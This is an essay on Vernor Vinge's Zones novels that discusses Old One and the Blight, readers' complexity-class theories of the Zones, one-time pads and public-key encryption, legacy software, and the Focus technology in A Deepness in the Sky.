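Old One is a Power that enters the story as a difficult customer of the Vrinimi Organization, which runs Relay. In Chapter 7, Ravna's boss Grondr explains that the marketing department chose the name as a joke. The Organization has known Old One for eleven years, which is old for a Power. For the past twenty days it has used more and more of Relay's capacity, reaching almost five per cent by that afternoon. Remote users now consult the archive more than local ones do, and ninety per cent of the remote requests come from Old One's account. It won't let Relay send the less urgent data by starship. The Organization has earned more in those twenty days than in the previous two years, but other customers are losing service and nobody knows how to tell a Power to leave.

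Vinge shows only the outward signs of a Power's activity and leaves the reader to imagine its thinking, which is an economical way to write about a mind that one cannot describe. He noted in the margin that Powers "only seem fickle/capricious because of our small interface with them". Grondr sees some network traffic and an offer to buy Pham, and has no idea what either is for. Ravna fears the offer and imagines Pham's mind spread across a million machines running simulations of human nature, while Pham looks forward to the Transcend and calls it Heaven.

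Pham Nuwen is already Old One's creature. When Ravna asks Old One for help against the Blight, the Power refuses, telling her that even if she could destroy the Blight, she would not make things better for those it has absorbed. In his interview with Gizmodo, Vinge paraphrased the refusal by comparing the humans to plants and Old One to a homeowner whose neighbour is poisoning them and swears at him when he objects. The homeowner could do something, but he is not willing to get into a shooting match over it, so he tells the plants that he is sorry and that they will have to put up with the neighbour.

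Some weeks later the Blight stops growing. In *Chapter 16*, one of the Skroderiders says it is settling into middle age. "Not clear to me why it slowed up", Vinge wrote in June 1991, unless it was planning its attack on Old One. He had written the superhuman mind's behaviour first and, like his characters, was trying to work out the motive afterwards.

Ravna and the Skroderiders are having a beach party when Pham walks up and says he owes her an apology. He says he is still trying to work out where he went wrong and does not think he has time to learn. He asks whether "the big boys" have wars. Ravna has heard only rumours. He tells her that the Powers do struggle, from more angles than anything down here, but normally gain so much from cooperating that he did not take the Blight seriously. He had thought it "a wimpy cur" that could not kill another Power in a billion years. Then one of the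 Skroderiders, whose memory is poor, asks who this is, and Ravna realises she does not know. Her computer shows that a single customer has seized three of Relay's main transceivers.

Old One, a Power dying thousands of light-years away, speaks through Pham and apologises for not being charming. It is busy trying to stay alive and is relying on Pham's instincts to work his body, so he drools and his eyes drift. Old One now sees that the attack on Relay was a diversion, and that the Blight is "something very old, very big". It has called down Ravna's ship to save her. It says that helping her will be a measure of something, then settles for vengeance as "a motive you would understand". It gives Pham a last gift and lets go of him. He screams and collapses, and the people on the beach see only a man having a fit.

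Vinge uses "vengeance" as he used "try emotions", supplying a human word and warning that it is only the nearest one. Unlike the prologue, the scene also shows that a mind can understand far more than the scholars at Relay and still be no safer from surprise. Old One made a bad mistake because it judged an unfamiliar enemy by what it knew of familiar ones, as the scholars had.

Just before the Blight eats it, Old One gives nearly the same opinion of the Blight that Vinge gave Gizmodo in 2011, when he called it a "bottom feeder" and not a high-performance superbeing. Such a mind could still eat Old One, because a parasite does not have to be more intelligent than its host, and the Blight has an ancient design that nobody recognises. If Vinge's ranking is right, the mind that readers see most closely is one of the lowest in the Transcend, and the higher ones hardly appear because they take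 no interest in the Beyond.

### Pham's last sight

Vinge repeats the arrangement one level up at the end of the book. In Chapter 41, Ravna finds Pham in the hold of the refugee ship with the Countermeasure's glowing arms deep in his chest. He is mumbling in a language she does not recognise and drawing on godshatter, the novel's word for what Old One put into him as it died. Pilgrim, a Tine watching over him, says that Pham has traded his normal personality for computation.

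When Pham can talk again, he tells Ravna that something beyond the Powers designed the device. He does not know what it has just done. It may be signalling to its makers, or it may be provoking a reaction much bigger than itself, as an insect bite does. He adds that the ghost of Old One is amused and thinks that seeing beyond the Powers was almost worth dying for. Old One is now in Ravna's usual position, guessing at a greater mind from the little it can see.

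Vinge narrates Pham's last minutes from Pham's point of view. The narrator says that nobody in the Slow Zone or even the Beyond could describe them, and so turns to "metaphor and simile". Pham is standing with Old One on a vast empty beach, where Ravna and the Tines are tiny creatures at their feet and the grains of sand are planets and stars. The sea has drawn back for a moment and let in "the brightness of thought", and on the horizon it is building into a dark wall higher than any mountain. This is as near as anyone in the book comes to whatever answered the signal. Old One's ghost touches Pham's mind the way a person might pet a loyal dog, then shows him that his memories of his earlier life are true. It had made him doubt them because it could not control him otherwise.

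Vinge had been wary of this viewpoint. In a note to the chapter, he considered telling most of the death scene from inside Pham, or even ("gulp") inside the godshatter, and wrote that the weakness was "the usual one of being inside a 'godly' character". But it would let him explain more clearly what was happening, and he was afraid that the ending looked ad hoc. In another note, he imagines a suspicious reader who has already watched the author pull one "Power beyond the Powers rabbit out of the hat" and expects him to cheat again by reviving Pham. The complaint about the first rabbit has some merit, because people can at least bargain with Old One, but Vinge shows the thing above it only through a wave and the damage it does.

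### What only the Transcend allows

These scenes leave it unclear whether the Powers are better than people or only much faster, but the map of the galaxy more clearly suggests that they are better. Civilisations in the Beyond have had machines of human intelligence for a very long time, but nobody can build a Power there, even with faster machines or more of them.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge listed several ways superhuman intelligence might arise on Earth. Computers might become intelligent enough, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, or people might become superhuman through intimate links with computers. The Beyond has all of these ingredients. Its network has connected worlds for billions of years and now reaches hundreds of millions of them, and the High Beyonders in the bar at Relay wear their computer links everywhere. Yet the network has not woken up, and the High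 Beyonders come close to superhuman intelligence but do not reach it. The network may be a poor test, since even its main lines carry less data than Ravna's wrist computer can on a local line.

The recipes in the archives suggest that a Power is more than a very fast program. If speed were the only difference, somebody in the Beyond could run the same program on a slower machine and get a slower Power. Pham more or less suggests doing this in *Chapter 8* when he says that people should test what they find at a safe distance. A Skroderider explains that nobody can examine these recipes properly outside the Transcend, because they describe machines that work only there, and on those machines the recipes become sentient. In the Middle and Low Beyond, ordinary caution is enough however sophisticated the threat. Waiting longer would not produce a Power there, so the Beyond must lack something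 other than speed.

Only the border of the Transcend fits Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. In the note about building artificial intelligence in the Slow Zone, the obstacle he described was a shortage of time, because the computing would take longer than a civilisation lasts.

The novel cannot show that a mind's quality matters apart from its speed, because both increase with distance from the galactic center. The Blight lives through ages in seconds, and it is also a kind of mind that no human could be, so either difference might explain why people lose to it. To separate the two, Vinge would have needed a human-level mind running at a Power's speed, or a Power slowed to a human's.

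The copies of Sjana and Arne come close to being fast humans. They run on the same network as the Blight, perhaps at a similar speed, and they are helpless against it, which suggests that they lack something other than speed. But Vinge never says how fast they think, and they are no longer really human, since they shrink enough to almost remember being human only on some parts of the network. Pham, conversely, carries a fragment of a Power in a human brain, which lets him direct a device that nobody else understands. He seems more like a man with a set of expert instructions than a slow Power, and he has to give up much of his own mind to follow them.

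Vinge therefore stipulates a difference in kind for his fictional galaxy, but nothing in the story gives a reason to believe that minds in general differ this way.

### Whether the Powers are too human

Christopher Meadows's one minor complaint in his 2003 Slashdot review was that most of the novel's nonhuman characters, including the Powers and the Blight, have "altogether too human a viewpoint". He also passed on an answer from Vinge's notes, that beings without such a viewpoint would probably not have much to do with those who have one. That is a good reply for the aliens in the bar and a fair one for Old One, since a Power that does business with Relay may well be easier to talk to than most. But it doesn't explain why the Blight is frustrated and relieved in the prologue, where it isn't talking to anybody.

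In a 1996 post to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement, Mark Crosby quoted another member, Damien Sullivan, who was glad to find the Powers "somewhat de-mystified". They use tools as people do, and do not move matter by thought. To Sullivan they were "like us, except much better". Crosby doubted that they were better and thought they were only adapted to their Zone, as other creatures are to theirs. He pointed out that Old One could not go down and work the Countermeasure itself but had to rebuild a human to do it. This is true, but adaptation does not explain Old One's understanding as well as it explains where Old One can live. The advantage runs mostly in one direction, since beings in the Transcend can make devices that work near the Slow Zone, whereas the peoples of the Beyond cannot even read the recipes for a Power safely.

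*An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* makes the opposite complaint to Meadows's, calling Vinge's vagueness about the inner workings and purposes of the Powers the novel's most frustrating feature. Vinge could hardly have satisfied both readers. Any detail he added would have come from a human mind and had to make sense to other humans, so it would have made the Powers more human still.

Vinge could show a faster mind more easily than a better one. An author can spend a month devising a plan that a character thinks up in a millisecond, and so portray a fast mind convincingly. But however long he takes, he can't write down an idea that he is unable to have. This is probably why the Blight's awakening mentions seconds and microseconds so often, and why, to portray a mind that is more than fast, Vinge uses shadows, beaches and people who admit that they do not understand.

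## What kind of physics could limit thought

Vinge never explains how a region of space could limit thought. The best-developed explanation comes from a reader, the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter, who posted *Re: Fire on the Deep, zones?* (1997) to a Usenet group for written science fiction. He rejected the other posters' speculations because each would only make computers in one Zone faster than those in another by a constant factor. In his view, the Zones differ in which classes of problem a physical computer can solve in a reasonable time, and a constant factor hardly affects that.

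### Why a faster computer is not enough

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Adding up n numbers takes about n steps, and comparing each of them with every other takes about n². Complexity classes group problems with similar growth. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. For example, a finished school timetable is easy to check for clashes, but making one may mean trying a huge number of arrangements. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

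Nobody has proved that such methods don't exist, and whether P equals NP is an open question. Many researchers also relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

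Suppose a puzzle has n yes-or-no choices, and so 2ⁿ possible answers. One computer tries a billion answers a second, and another is a thousand times faster. The last column is for the slower computer using a hypothetical method that needs only n³ steps.

| Choices | Every answer, slower computer | Every answer, faster computer | n³ steps, slower computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days | 19 minutes | 0.1 milliseconds |
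| 60 | 37 years | 13 days | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 40 billion years | 1 millisecond |

The faster computer gains about ten choices, because each extra choice doubles the number of answers and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. A computer a million times faster would gain about twenty. The better method makes all three puzzles trivial. (Not every polynomial method is this good, and one that took n⁵⁰ steps would be useless.)

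People can also make up for a constant slowdown by building more computers or waiting longer. If the Slow Zone only made computers a thousand times slower, some civilisation there would eventually have built a thousand times as many and left faster than light. In the novel nobody does, although the Zones have existed for billions of years. This is a good reason to take Pearlmutter's objection to the speed theories seriously, whatever one makes of his alternative.

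### A cargo of random numbers

Two of Pearlmutter's three clues are about secret messages. When Ravna meets the Skroderiders, their ship is carrying one third of a one-time pad, which *One-Time Pads and Vernam's "Cipher Printing Telegraph Systems" Paper* (2009) describes as the only cipher that is mathematically unbreakable. The sender numbers the letters from 0 to 25 and adds a random number from the pad to each, starting again from 0 after 25. With the random number 20, H (7) becomes B (1). The receiver subtracts the same numbers, using a copy of the pad. An eavesdropper who tries every possible pad will get every possible message of that length and can't tell which one the sender wrote, so more computing power doesn't help.

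The pad has to be truly random, though. In a note from January 1991, Vinge listed ways to break a pad, and thought you might be able to do it if you knew the algorithm that produced the numbers, even without its starting value.

Pads are also inconvenient, because they have to be as long as all the messages they will ever protect and somebody has to deliver them. The security company at Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home civilisation, splits this pad into three parts and sends each with a different carrier. The customer combines the parts into a pad that could serve a dozen worlds. By weight, such material is about the most valuable freight in the Beyond, but it loses that value if anyone suspects it has been copied.

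Public-key encryption would make these couriers unnecessary. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps secret a second key that unscrambles it. RSA, the best-known system, relies on multiplication of two large prime numbers being easy while recovering them from the product seems to be hard. Pearlmutter asked why the people of the Beyond do not use something like RSA, which on ordinary assumptions gets safer as computers get faster.

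Suppose encrypting a message with an n-bit key takes n³ steps and breaking the encryption takes 2ⁿ. If everybody's computers become a thousand times faster, the sender can replace a 100-bit key with a 1,000-bit key and wait no longer than before, while the code-breaker can break keys only about ten bits longer in the same time. The real figures for RSA are different because known factoring methods are much faster than trying every case, but the gap widens in the same way.

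According to Pearlmutter, Pham makes the same suggestion in the novel, and people laugh at him and explain that public-key encryption is not secure in the Beyond. Other readers describe a much shorter passage. On the cypherpunks mailing list, whose members wanted to protect privacy with cryptography, Jim Gillogly (1995) replied in *Re: Vinge on PKE ?* to someone who remembered a passing reference to humans' naivety in trusting public keys. Eric Hughes (1995), one of the list's founders, called it a great one-liner in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep*. The trade in pads already implies that people in the Beyond do not trust public-key encryption, so the argument does not depend on the passage's length.

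Pearlmutter concluded from this that the usual models of computation do not hold in the Beyond. If computers there can solve NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as anything in NP) in polynomial time, code-breakers can defeat encryption even if the sender uses a longer key.

### Other reasons to distrust public keys

The cypherpunks had discussed this two years earlier and had simpler explanations, neither of which requires a change of complexity class. Wei Dai (1995) found the distrust in *A Fire Upon the Deep* sensible because nobody in Vinge's galaxy can know how much computing power an enemy has. Gillogly thought that inhabitants of the faster Zones could factor large numbers more quickly than people in slower Zones could list them.

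But if the enemy's only advantage is speed, a longer key is an easy defence. On the same simple assumptions as before, the sender needs 40 extra bits against an enemy whose computers are a trillion times faster, and 100 against one whose computers are 10³⁰ times faster. A cautious sender could add a thousand bits and stop worrying about speed. Dai's explanation works better if the sender also doesn't know the enemy's methods. On a network billions of years old, somebody may long ago have discovered a quick way to factor large numbers, which would be a reason to pay for couriers even if physics were the same everywhere.

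Pearlmutter's explanation also assumes more than it needs to. Breaking RSA only requires fast factoring, and nobody has shown that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which calculates using quantum states, could factor in polynomial time. No one knows how to make such a machine solve NP-complete problems as quickly. A Beyond whose only computing advantage was good quantum computers could therefore have broken RSA while many other problems remained hard.

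In a postscript, Pearlmutter wrote that if people can build quantum computers, then by his definitions we may not live in the Slow Zone. He added that Vinge knew this when he wrote the book. That seems doubtful, at least for factoring, because the novel came out two years before Shor's result.

### The calculation before each jump

The third clue is that a ship's computers must complete a calculation for every faster-than-light jump. Pearlmutter supposed that a ship cannot jump if the calculation takes too long, presumably because something has changed in the meantime. Late in the novel, the Zone storm catches a warship that has been making five jumps a second. One of its crew reports that the computers have not committed to a jump for more than twenty seconds, and another says they are in the Slow Zone.

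The ship's jumps stop completely instead of slowing down, which suggests that it has lost more than speed. Pearlmutter's deadline weakens this evidence a little, because a computer slightly too slow to finish in time fails as completely as one that could never finish. But nobody in the Slow Zone gets round the problem with a bigger computer, which supports his account. A calculation that grows exponentially would explain this, since even a computer the size of a planet might handle only a few dozen more choices than the ship's.

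The slowing within the Beyond looks more like an ordinary loss of speed. The warship's captain thinks of his processors as working a bit more slowly with every light-year, or not at all. Vinge puts both descriptions in one sentence, so he may not have chosen between gradual slowing and stopping altogether.

### A complexity class for each Zone

Pearlmutter also assigned a complexity class to each Zone. In the Slow Zone, as on Earth, a real computer can solve problems in P in polynomial time. In the Beyond it can also solve NP-hard problems, and harder ones become solvable at each higher level.

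Vinge put the Unthinking Depths below P, at something like "Poly-Log". If he meant time, the number of steps there can grow only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and a mind with that limit could find a word in a sorted list of a million in about that many steps, by repeatedly halving the list, but could not read the whole list. It might remember things well enough and still be unable to add a long column of figures or follow an argument to the end.

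In the Transcend, he wrote, even undecidable problems become solvable. No ordinary computer program can solve such a problem in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that one example is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop.

Differences in computational class give a precise meaning to Vinge's idea of a mind that is better in kind. A faster computer solves slightly larger cases of the same problems, so it corresponds to weak superhumanity. A computer of a higher class can finish work that the faster one would never finish in practice, and one that solves undecidable problems can do work that the faster one could not do even with unlimited time.

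Pearlmutter's scheme makes the two borders of the Beyond different in a way that fits the novel surprisingly well, though he did not compare them himself. A computer in the Slow Zone can solve any problem in NP by trying every answer, so it lacks only the time to match a machine in the Beyond. Slow Zone civilisations also lack the time to build artificial intelligence, whereas waiting does not help anyone in the Beyond build a Power. A theory based on speed cannot explain this difference between the borders.

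The scheme may also explain the blind spots that let the Countermeasure escape. A machine that could solve Turing's problem for ordinary programs could determine what any software from the Beyond would do. But Turing's proof also applies one level up, so the machine could not always predict machines of its own kind. The Blight could therefore be infallible about human software and still miss something hidden in itself. A more powerful machine could exist that would not miss it, and a still more powerful one above that, without end. None of this is in the post, and Vinge explains the blind spots only as somebody's deliberate work.

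The lower border is harder to believe in. New physics might well provide the Beyond with a resource that computers can use but that doesn't affect ordinary matter. The Depths, however, would have to prevent something that matter already does. A row of a million dominoes falls in a million successive steps, and a suitable arrangement of dominoes can calculate. A law that prevented the calculation would have to stop the dominoes from falling, or else apply only to dominoes that were computing. One of Finney's correspondents took this odd selectivity as a sign of design.

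### Solid, liquid and gas

Pearlmutter also thought there were strong hints that the Zones consist of particles that inhibit computation and attract one another over long distances. In his account, the particles form a solid in the Unthinking Depths, so the border with the Slow Zone is abrupt and stable. In the Slow Zone they form a liquid, which is largely uniform but has waves and foam at its surface. In the Beyond they form a gas that gets thinner further out, so computers work better there, and the Transcend has no particles.

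The text supports some of this well. The Zones roughly follow the average density of matter in the galaxy, as a cloud of mutually attracting particles might. Blueshell, a Skroderider, describes the disturbed surface of the Slow Zone as a fractal with a dimension close to three, "like foam and spray". A smooth surface has dimension two and a solid volume three, so this one is crumpled enough to nearly fill the space around it. He also warns that the comparison with a sea storm is imperfect.

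The comparison of the Depths to a solid is less convincing because it implies an abrupt border. Pham remembers his crew near the edge of the Depths as stupid but still able to tamper with their life-support system, and an abrupt border should leave little room for people in that condition.

Storms are a more serious problem for the liquid explanation. In the ship's records, the fastest surges move a light-year in a second, more than 30 million times the speed of light, and the one that catches the Out of Band II is at least two hundred light-years high. Particles could not move that fast under known physics, least of all in the Slow Zone, where nothing else outruns light. Pearlmutter might answer that the gas in the lower Beyond condenses in place, like mist forming, so the border moves without the particles travelling far. But something would still have to make the gas condense across many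 light-years almost at once.

The particles also fit badly with the complexity classes. Pearlmutter wrote that computation gets faster as the gas gets thinner, which is the kind of gradual improvement he had rejected in other people's theories. Drag would multiply a computer's running time but would not turn an exponential problem into a polynomial one. A gas that thins gradually also doesn't suggest any point at which an undecidable problem would become soluble. He seems to have had one good idea about what the Zones do and another about what their borders look like, without connecting them.

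### Brains under the same law

For any of this to limit thought, brains must be subject to the same laws as computers. Vinge assumes they are, since both fail in the Depths. Pearlmutter did not explain why living minds pass through the Beyond unchanged while machines decline, but his scheme fits the obvious answer that brains evolved in the Slow Zone and use only the physics available there, whereas a machine from further out may depend on calculations that are impossible lower down.

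But if a brain can think like a person using only the physics of the Slow Zone, a machine should be able to do so too. Vinge's note allows such a machine to run there but makes it impractical to invent. In Pearlmutter's terms, running a mind might be in P, while designing one means searching through an enormous number of candidates. Evolution did find such a design in the Slow Zone without help from the Beyond, though it took much longer than Vinge's civilisations last.

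Complexity classes are also poorly suited to measuring a particular mind, because they describe how work grows as problems grow without limit. A brain has a fixed size and deals with problems of limited size, and a class alone does not determine how long any of those problems takes or imply that someone near a border will score 60 on an intelligence test.

The novel is more specific when the storm leaves the Out of Band II in the Slow Zone. The ship's emergency computers cannot translate natural languages. The ship still accepts spoken commands, but no longer handles slang or sarcasm reliably. It loses the software that made its library almost as easy to use as one's own memory. Some of its independent devices are too limited to interpret the command to switch off. Computers on Earth now routinely translate natural languages using ordinary polynomial-time calculation, so either Vinge underestimated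 what the Slow Zone's physics allows, or the ship's emergency equipment is poor.

Being able to solve hard search problems would help a mind more than the timetable example suggests, though it is not obviously the same as being wise. A computer can quickly check whether a short program reproduces a set of observations within a fixed number of steps, so finding the shortest such program is a search of the same kind. A mind that did this easily could find patterns that human scientists would miss and a short proof of any theorem that had one. But it would still need the right observations, and it would have no quick check for deciding what to want or whom to trust. Old One, for example, misjudged the Blight despite its computing power.

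### What Vinge said about it

Pearlmutter believed that Vinge, a computer science professor, had planted the clues deliberately and was basically joking by building a cosmology on theoretical computer science where other writers use physics. But in January 1995 Hughes reported that he had asked Vinge about the public-key line a few months earlier, and that Vinge "got lucky on this one". Vinge had thought that some advance in theory might one day make public-key encryption look ridiculous, and had not been thinking about differences in computing power between the Zones.

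This evidence is second-hand and concerns only one of the clues, but it is the strongest against Pearlmutter's account of Vinge's intentions. It does not refute his reading of the Zones. Hughes himself thought relative computing power made much better sense of the line, especially since he saw hints in the novel of machines more powerful than any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He did not say what the hints were, but he noticed them two years before Pearlmutter put undecidable problems in the Transcend.

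A 1999 post to the Extropians' mailing list, *Re: Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky*, goes further, claiming that Vinge had "suggested elsewhere" that the Zones really are limits on computation. The writer, who did not say where Vinge had suggested this, was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had found some of the technological limits in *A Deepness in the Sky* arbitrary. Even if the claim is right, a limit on computation could still be a limit on speed or memory. The writer only guessed that complexity classes were involved, proposing that the physics of the Beyond might allow a new kind of computer that solves NP-complete problems efficiently. People there could use it to create artificial intelligence and to do the calculations for faster-than-light travel.

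That guess requires neither the particles nor a separate class for every Zone, and it partly answers the doubt in Vinge's notes about why the same borders should affect both intelligence and travel. Vinge put the calculation for each jump into the novel, but his readers came up with the idea that it belongs to a class of problems the Slow Zone cannot handle.

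## A civilisation that does not know it has a ceiling

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place entirely in the Slow Zone, about 8,000 years from now, and nobody in it has heard of the Zones. Its people have settled hundreds of planetary systems without building a machine that thinks, and they assume this is how the universe works. Readers who start with this book don't know about the Zones either. In an interview with Prometheus (1999), a libertarian science fiction newsletter, Vinge treated the real reason for the limit as a spoiler.

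Two human fleets arrive at the OnOff star, which shines for 35 years in every 250 and is almost dark for the rest. The inhabitants of its one planet, whom the humans call Spiders, hibernate until the star relights. One fleet belongs to the Qeng Ho, Pham Nuwen's traders, and the other to the Emergents, an authoritarian society that has recently recovered from a collapse. The Emergents ambush the Qeng Ho and win, but the fighting cripples both fleets. Nobody can leave until the Spiders have built an industry that can repair starships, so the survivors wait nearby for decades under Emergent rule. Pham is among them, posing as a foolish old man.

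### The Failed Dreams

The characters use the name "Failed Dreams" for technologies they have given up on, including artificial intelligence, faster-than-light travel, very long life and nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule). They do have medicine that keeps people alive for 300 to 500 years, and coldsleep that lets them skip centuries. Even so, Finney (1999) called this "a depressingly limited future" in *Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky*.

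To most of the characters, these disappointments are ancient history. Ezr Vinh, a young Qeng Ho trader, studies the Dawn Age, which is roughly our own period. In the opening chapters, which Tor's website reprinted as *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge’s A Deepness in the Sky* (2023), he thinks that people never had higher dreams or were more naive than in that period. The novelist Jo Walton points out in *A Finite Future* that most people in the book accept the technology they have and get on with making money and raising children. Pham cannot accept it, because he was born among swords and castles, reached the best technology in human space within one lifetime, and wants more. Vinge told Prometheus that Pham's head "kept hitting against the ceiling of the limitations".

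Vinge said in the same interview that if no singularity happens, people in about 70 years may look back on the technical hopes of the 1990s as failed dreams too. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes how one failure could lead to the others without anyone reaching a limit set by the laws of physics. Programmers find that they cannot make use of faster hardware, and their largest projects fail so badly that they have to be abandoned. Customers then stop asking for better chips, manufacturers slow down, and research on materials stagnates, partly because it depended on each new generation of computers. Artificial intelligence never arrives, and neither do nanotechnology's general-purpose assemblers, which would have needed something like it.

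### Ten thousand years of old programs

The Qeng Ho use software that people have been adding to for thousands of years. Their clocks apply elaborate corrections for travel near the speed of light, but a small program underneath just counts seconds. The count starts at the zero second of an early operating system, which readers can recognise as Unix, though the Qeng Ho believe it starts some months earlier, with the first human footstep on the Moon.

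Their libraries hold a program for almost any purpose, so a "programmer-archaeologist" spends more time finding and adapting old code than writing new code. In one coldsleep emergency, the crew adapt a program written for a similar crisis 500 years earlier. But the layers of older code underneath were often written for very different situations, and they sometimes conflict. The software researcher Alex Groce quotes a passage in which such conflicts are the most common cause of accidents in space. When the young Pham suggests rewriting everything, his teachers tell him that a thousand programmers as good as he is would need a century and would end up with a different mess.

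Groce reads the novel as assuming that Fred Brooks was right in his essay "No Silver Bullet". Brooks, a computer scientist, argued in the 1980s that no single new technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Better tools remove the accidental difficulties of programming, but most of the remaining difficulty comes from the complexity of the program's job. A rewrite would therefore not help Pham much, since a starship's software is complicated largely because starships are complicated.

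In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, an online debate organised by Hanson (1998), the novelist David Brin suggested that humanity might avoid both a singularity and self-destruction by retreating into a more traditional society. Vinge expected such a world to have its own falls and recoveries, and added his best-known remark on the subject, that "the prospect of 10000 years of legacy software" (old code that people still depend on) was almost as intimidating as anything else under discussion. He put a smiley after it, but later on the same page he named software as the most likely barrier to progress.

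Vinge called the barrier Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Moore's Law is the long-running exponential growth in computing hardware. Under the Counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. To double the effectiveness, engineers would have to square the power, from a million operations a second to a trillion. To double it again, they would need a trillion trillion. Exponential growth in hardware would therefore bring only linear gains in what computers can do. Vinge admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness" and was not claiming that the principle was true. He used it again seven years later in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), in a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever", and gave *A Deepness in the Sky* as the fictional example.

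### How a well-run civilisation falls

Planetary civilisations in the novel rise, stay near the technological limit for a while and collapse. Humans on Earth have wiped themselves out four times, and people from elsewhere have resettled the planet. The Qeng Ho broadcast technical knowledge and common standards between the stars so that collapsed civilisations recover sooner and make better customers.

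The collapse Vinge shows in most detail is at Namqem, a rich system whose people are well educated and know a great deal of history. He told Prometheus that he had wanted a disaster without an invasion or a natural catastrophe. The people of Namqem keep making their economy more efficient, for instance by holding smaller stocks and delivering goods just in time. Each improvement removes some slack, until a small breakdown can spread. Interest groups also win special rules for themselves, which make the system harder to change. Vinge could not remember which economist he had taken this second idea from, but it sounds like Mancur Olson's theory of why stable societies decline.

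The people of Namqem understand the danger but do not escape it. Pham brings a Qeng Ho fleet to help, and Vinge was willing to believe that Pham saved a few billion lives. But even a perfect rescue would have put Namqem back on course for the same disaster, which Vinge called "a very discouraging conclusion". He leaned towards that conclusion for any society whose technology has levelled off, but hoped he was wrong.

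The technological ceiling makes this worse, because Namqem cannot escape a shortage by inventing something, as a growing civilisation can. It has nothing left to invent and can only run what it has with less slack.

### Focus

The Emergents do without artificial intelligence by turning people into parts of their computer systems. They use mindrot, a virus that began as a plague on their home world. It settles in the brain, where technicians use a machine like a medical scanner to make it release toxins at chosen points. By adjusting these releases, they fix the victim's mind on a single speciality. The Emergents call this state Focus and its victims "zipheads". *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (Walton, 2011) describes Focused translators, pilots and designers who ignore everything except their work. Other zipheads supply the judgement in the Emergents' automation. The Emergents control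 three planets this way.

The opening chapters show what Focus is for before the reader learns that it exists. Ezr spends a shift cleaning the filters in his fleet's bacteria tanks. Machines do most of the work, but a person has to make the decisions that are beyond the best automation. His crewmate Qiwi has noticed that the Emergents are unusually good at automation and planning. After a banquet with the Emergents the night before, his girlfriend Trixia Bonsol, a linguist, told him that they talk like people used to owning others. Ezr objected that "Technical people don't make good slaves", because complicated systems fall apart without their willing cooperation. This is true of ordinary slaves, but Focus makes its victims want nothing except the work. The Emergents later use it on Trixia, who becomes their translator of the Spiders' language.

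Vinge had imagined something similar in his 1993 paper, which suggested that a superhuman mind might contain human-like components with "a one-sidedness, a *dedication*" that would put them in a mental hospital today. In the novel, ordinary human managers run the components, without a superhuman mind. In 1998 Vinge thought that the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with a vast society of lesser agents working beneath it. The Emergent leader Tomas Nau, with his staff of obsessive experts, looks a little like that. It is not entirely clear why the result stays below the Zone's limit, but perhaps people exchange information too slowly to add up to one mind.

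For centuries Pham has wanted to build an interstellar empire that could end the cycle of collapses. Neither his traders nor their software can coordinate one, but he sees that Focused administrators could. He gives up the plan only when Ezr confronts him and he understands what Focus does to its victims. Walton recalls readers saying online that they would use Focus if it were voluntary and reversible, and she replies that employers would soon hire only those who volunteered.

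### Hanson's review

Robin Hanson had questioned runaway improvement on the Extropians' list in 1996, and he posted his review of the book there on 2 March 1999, just after finishing it. He liked the idea of a limited future, because a detailed enough picture might help people judge how likely such limits are and perhaps avoid them. He found the limits on software complexity plausible and thought they could explain the lack of artificial intelligence and possibly the modest life extension. The lack of progress in physics seemed "more arbitrary" to him, though he allowed that very subtle effects might stay hidden for millennia.

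He was more puzzled that nobody had developed nanotechnology. One civilisation comes close with its localizers, dust-sized sensors that Pham secretly controls, but shows no other sign of having mastered complexity. He was most puzzled by how little of each solar system people use. Populations stay in the billions, and the asteroids are nearly empty. He also doubted that nuclear weapons, the worst weapons in the story, could destroy civilisations so thoroughly that outsiders had to resettle their worlds.

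Hanson then checked the numbers. Ships come to one great meeting from 300 systems, after voyages of 100 to 1,000 years, and about a third of their home civilisations will have fallen by the time they return. If the risk is the same every year, an average civilisation must last about two and a half times as long as a round trip, or 500 to 5,000 years. Hanson worked out that 500 years of growth at current rates would multiply an economy by ten billion, which is equivalent to doubling every 15 years. Even if growth were much slower, with only ten doublings in an average lifetime, a civilisation that outlived another by one such lifetime would be about a thousand times richer. A very few of the oldest civilisations should therefore own most of human space, but nothing in the book suggests that they do.

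This calculation assumes that growth continues until the fall. In Vinge's universe technology levels off within a few centuries, so a civilisation might spend most of its life at about the same size. But people who have stopped inventing could still build more habitats, so the question of the asteroids remains.

The first reply, which appeared about an hour later, is the post that attributes to Vinge the idea that the Zones limit computation. The archived copy does not name its author, but Hanson answered the same afternoon and quoted a paragraph of the reply under Hal Finney's name, so Finney wrote it. Finney thought the localizers were not far beyond the tiny mechanical devices that engineers could already make in bulk, and were not necessarily a step towards nanotechnology. He seems right about that, but he was less convincing about the asteroids. He suggested that people who expect their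 civilisation to last only a few thousand years might not bother with long projects, and Hanson replied that many short projects would fill the asteroids just as well.

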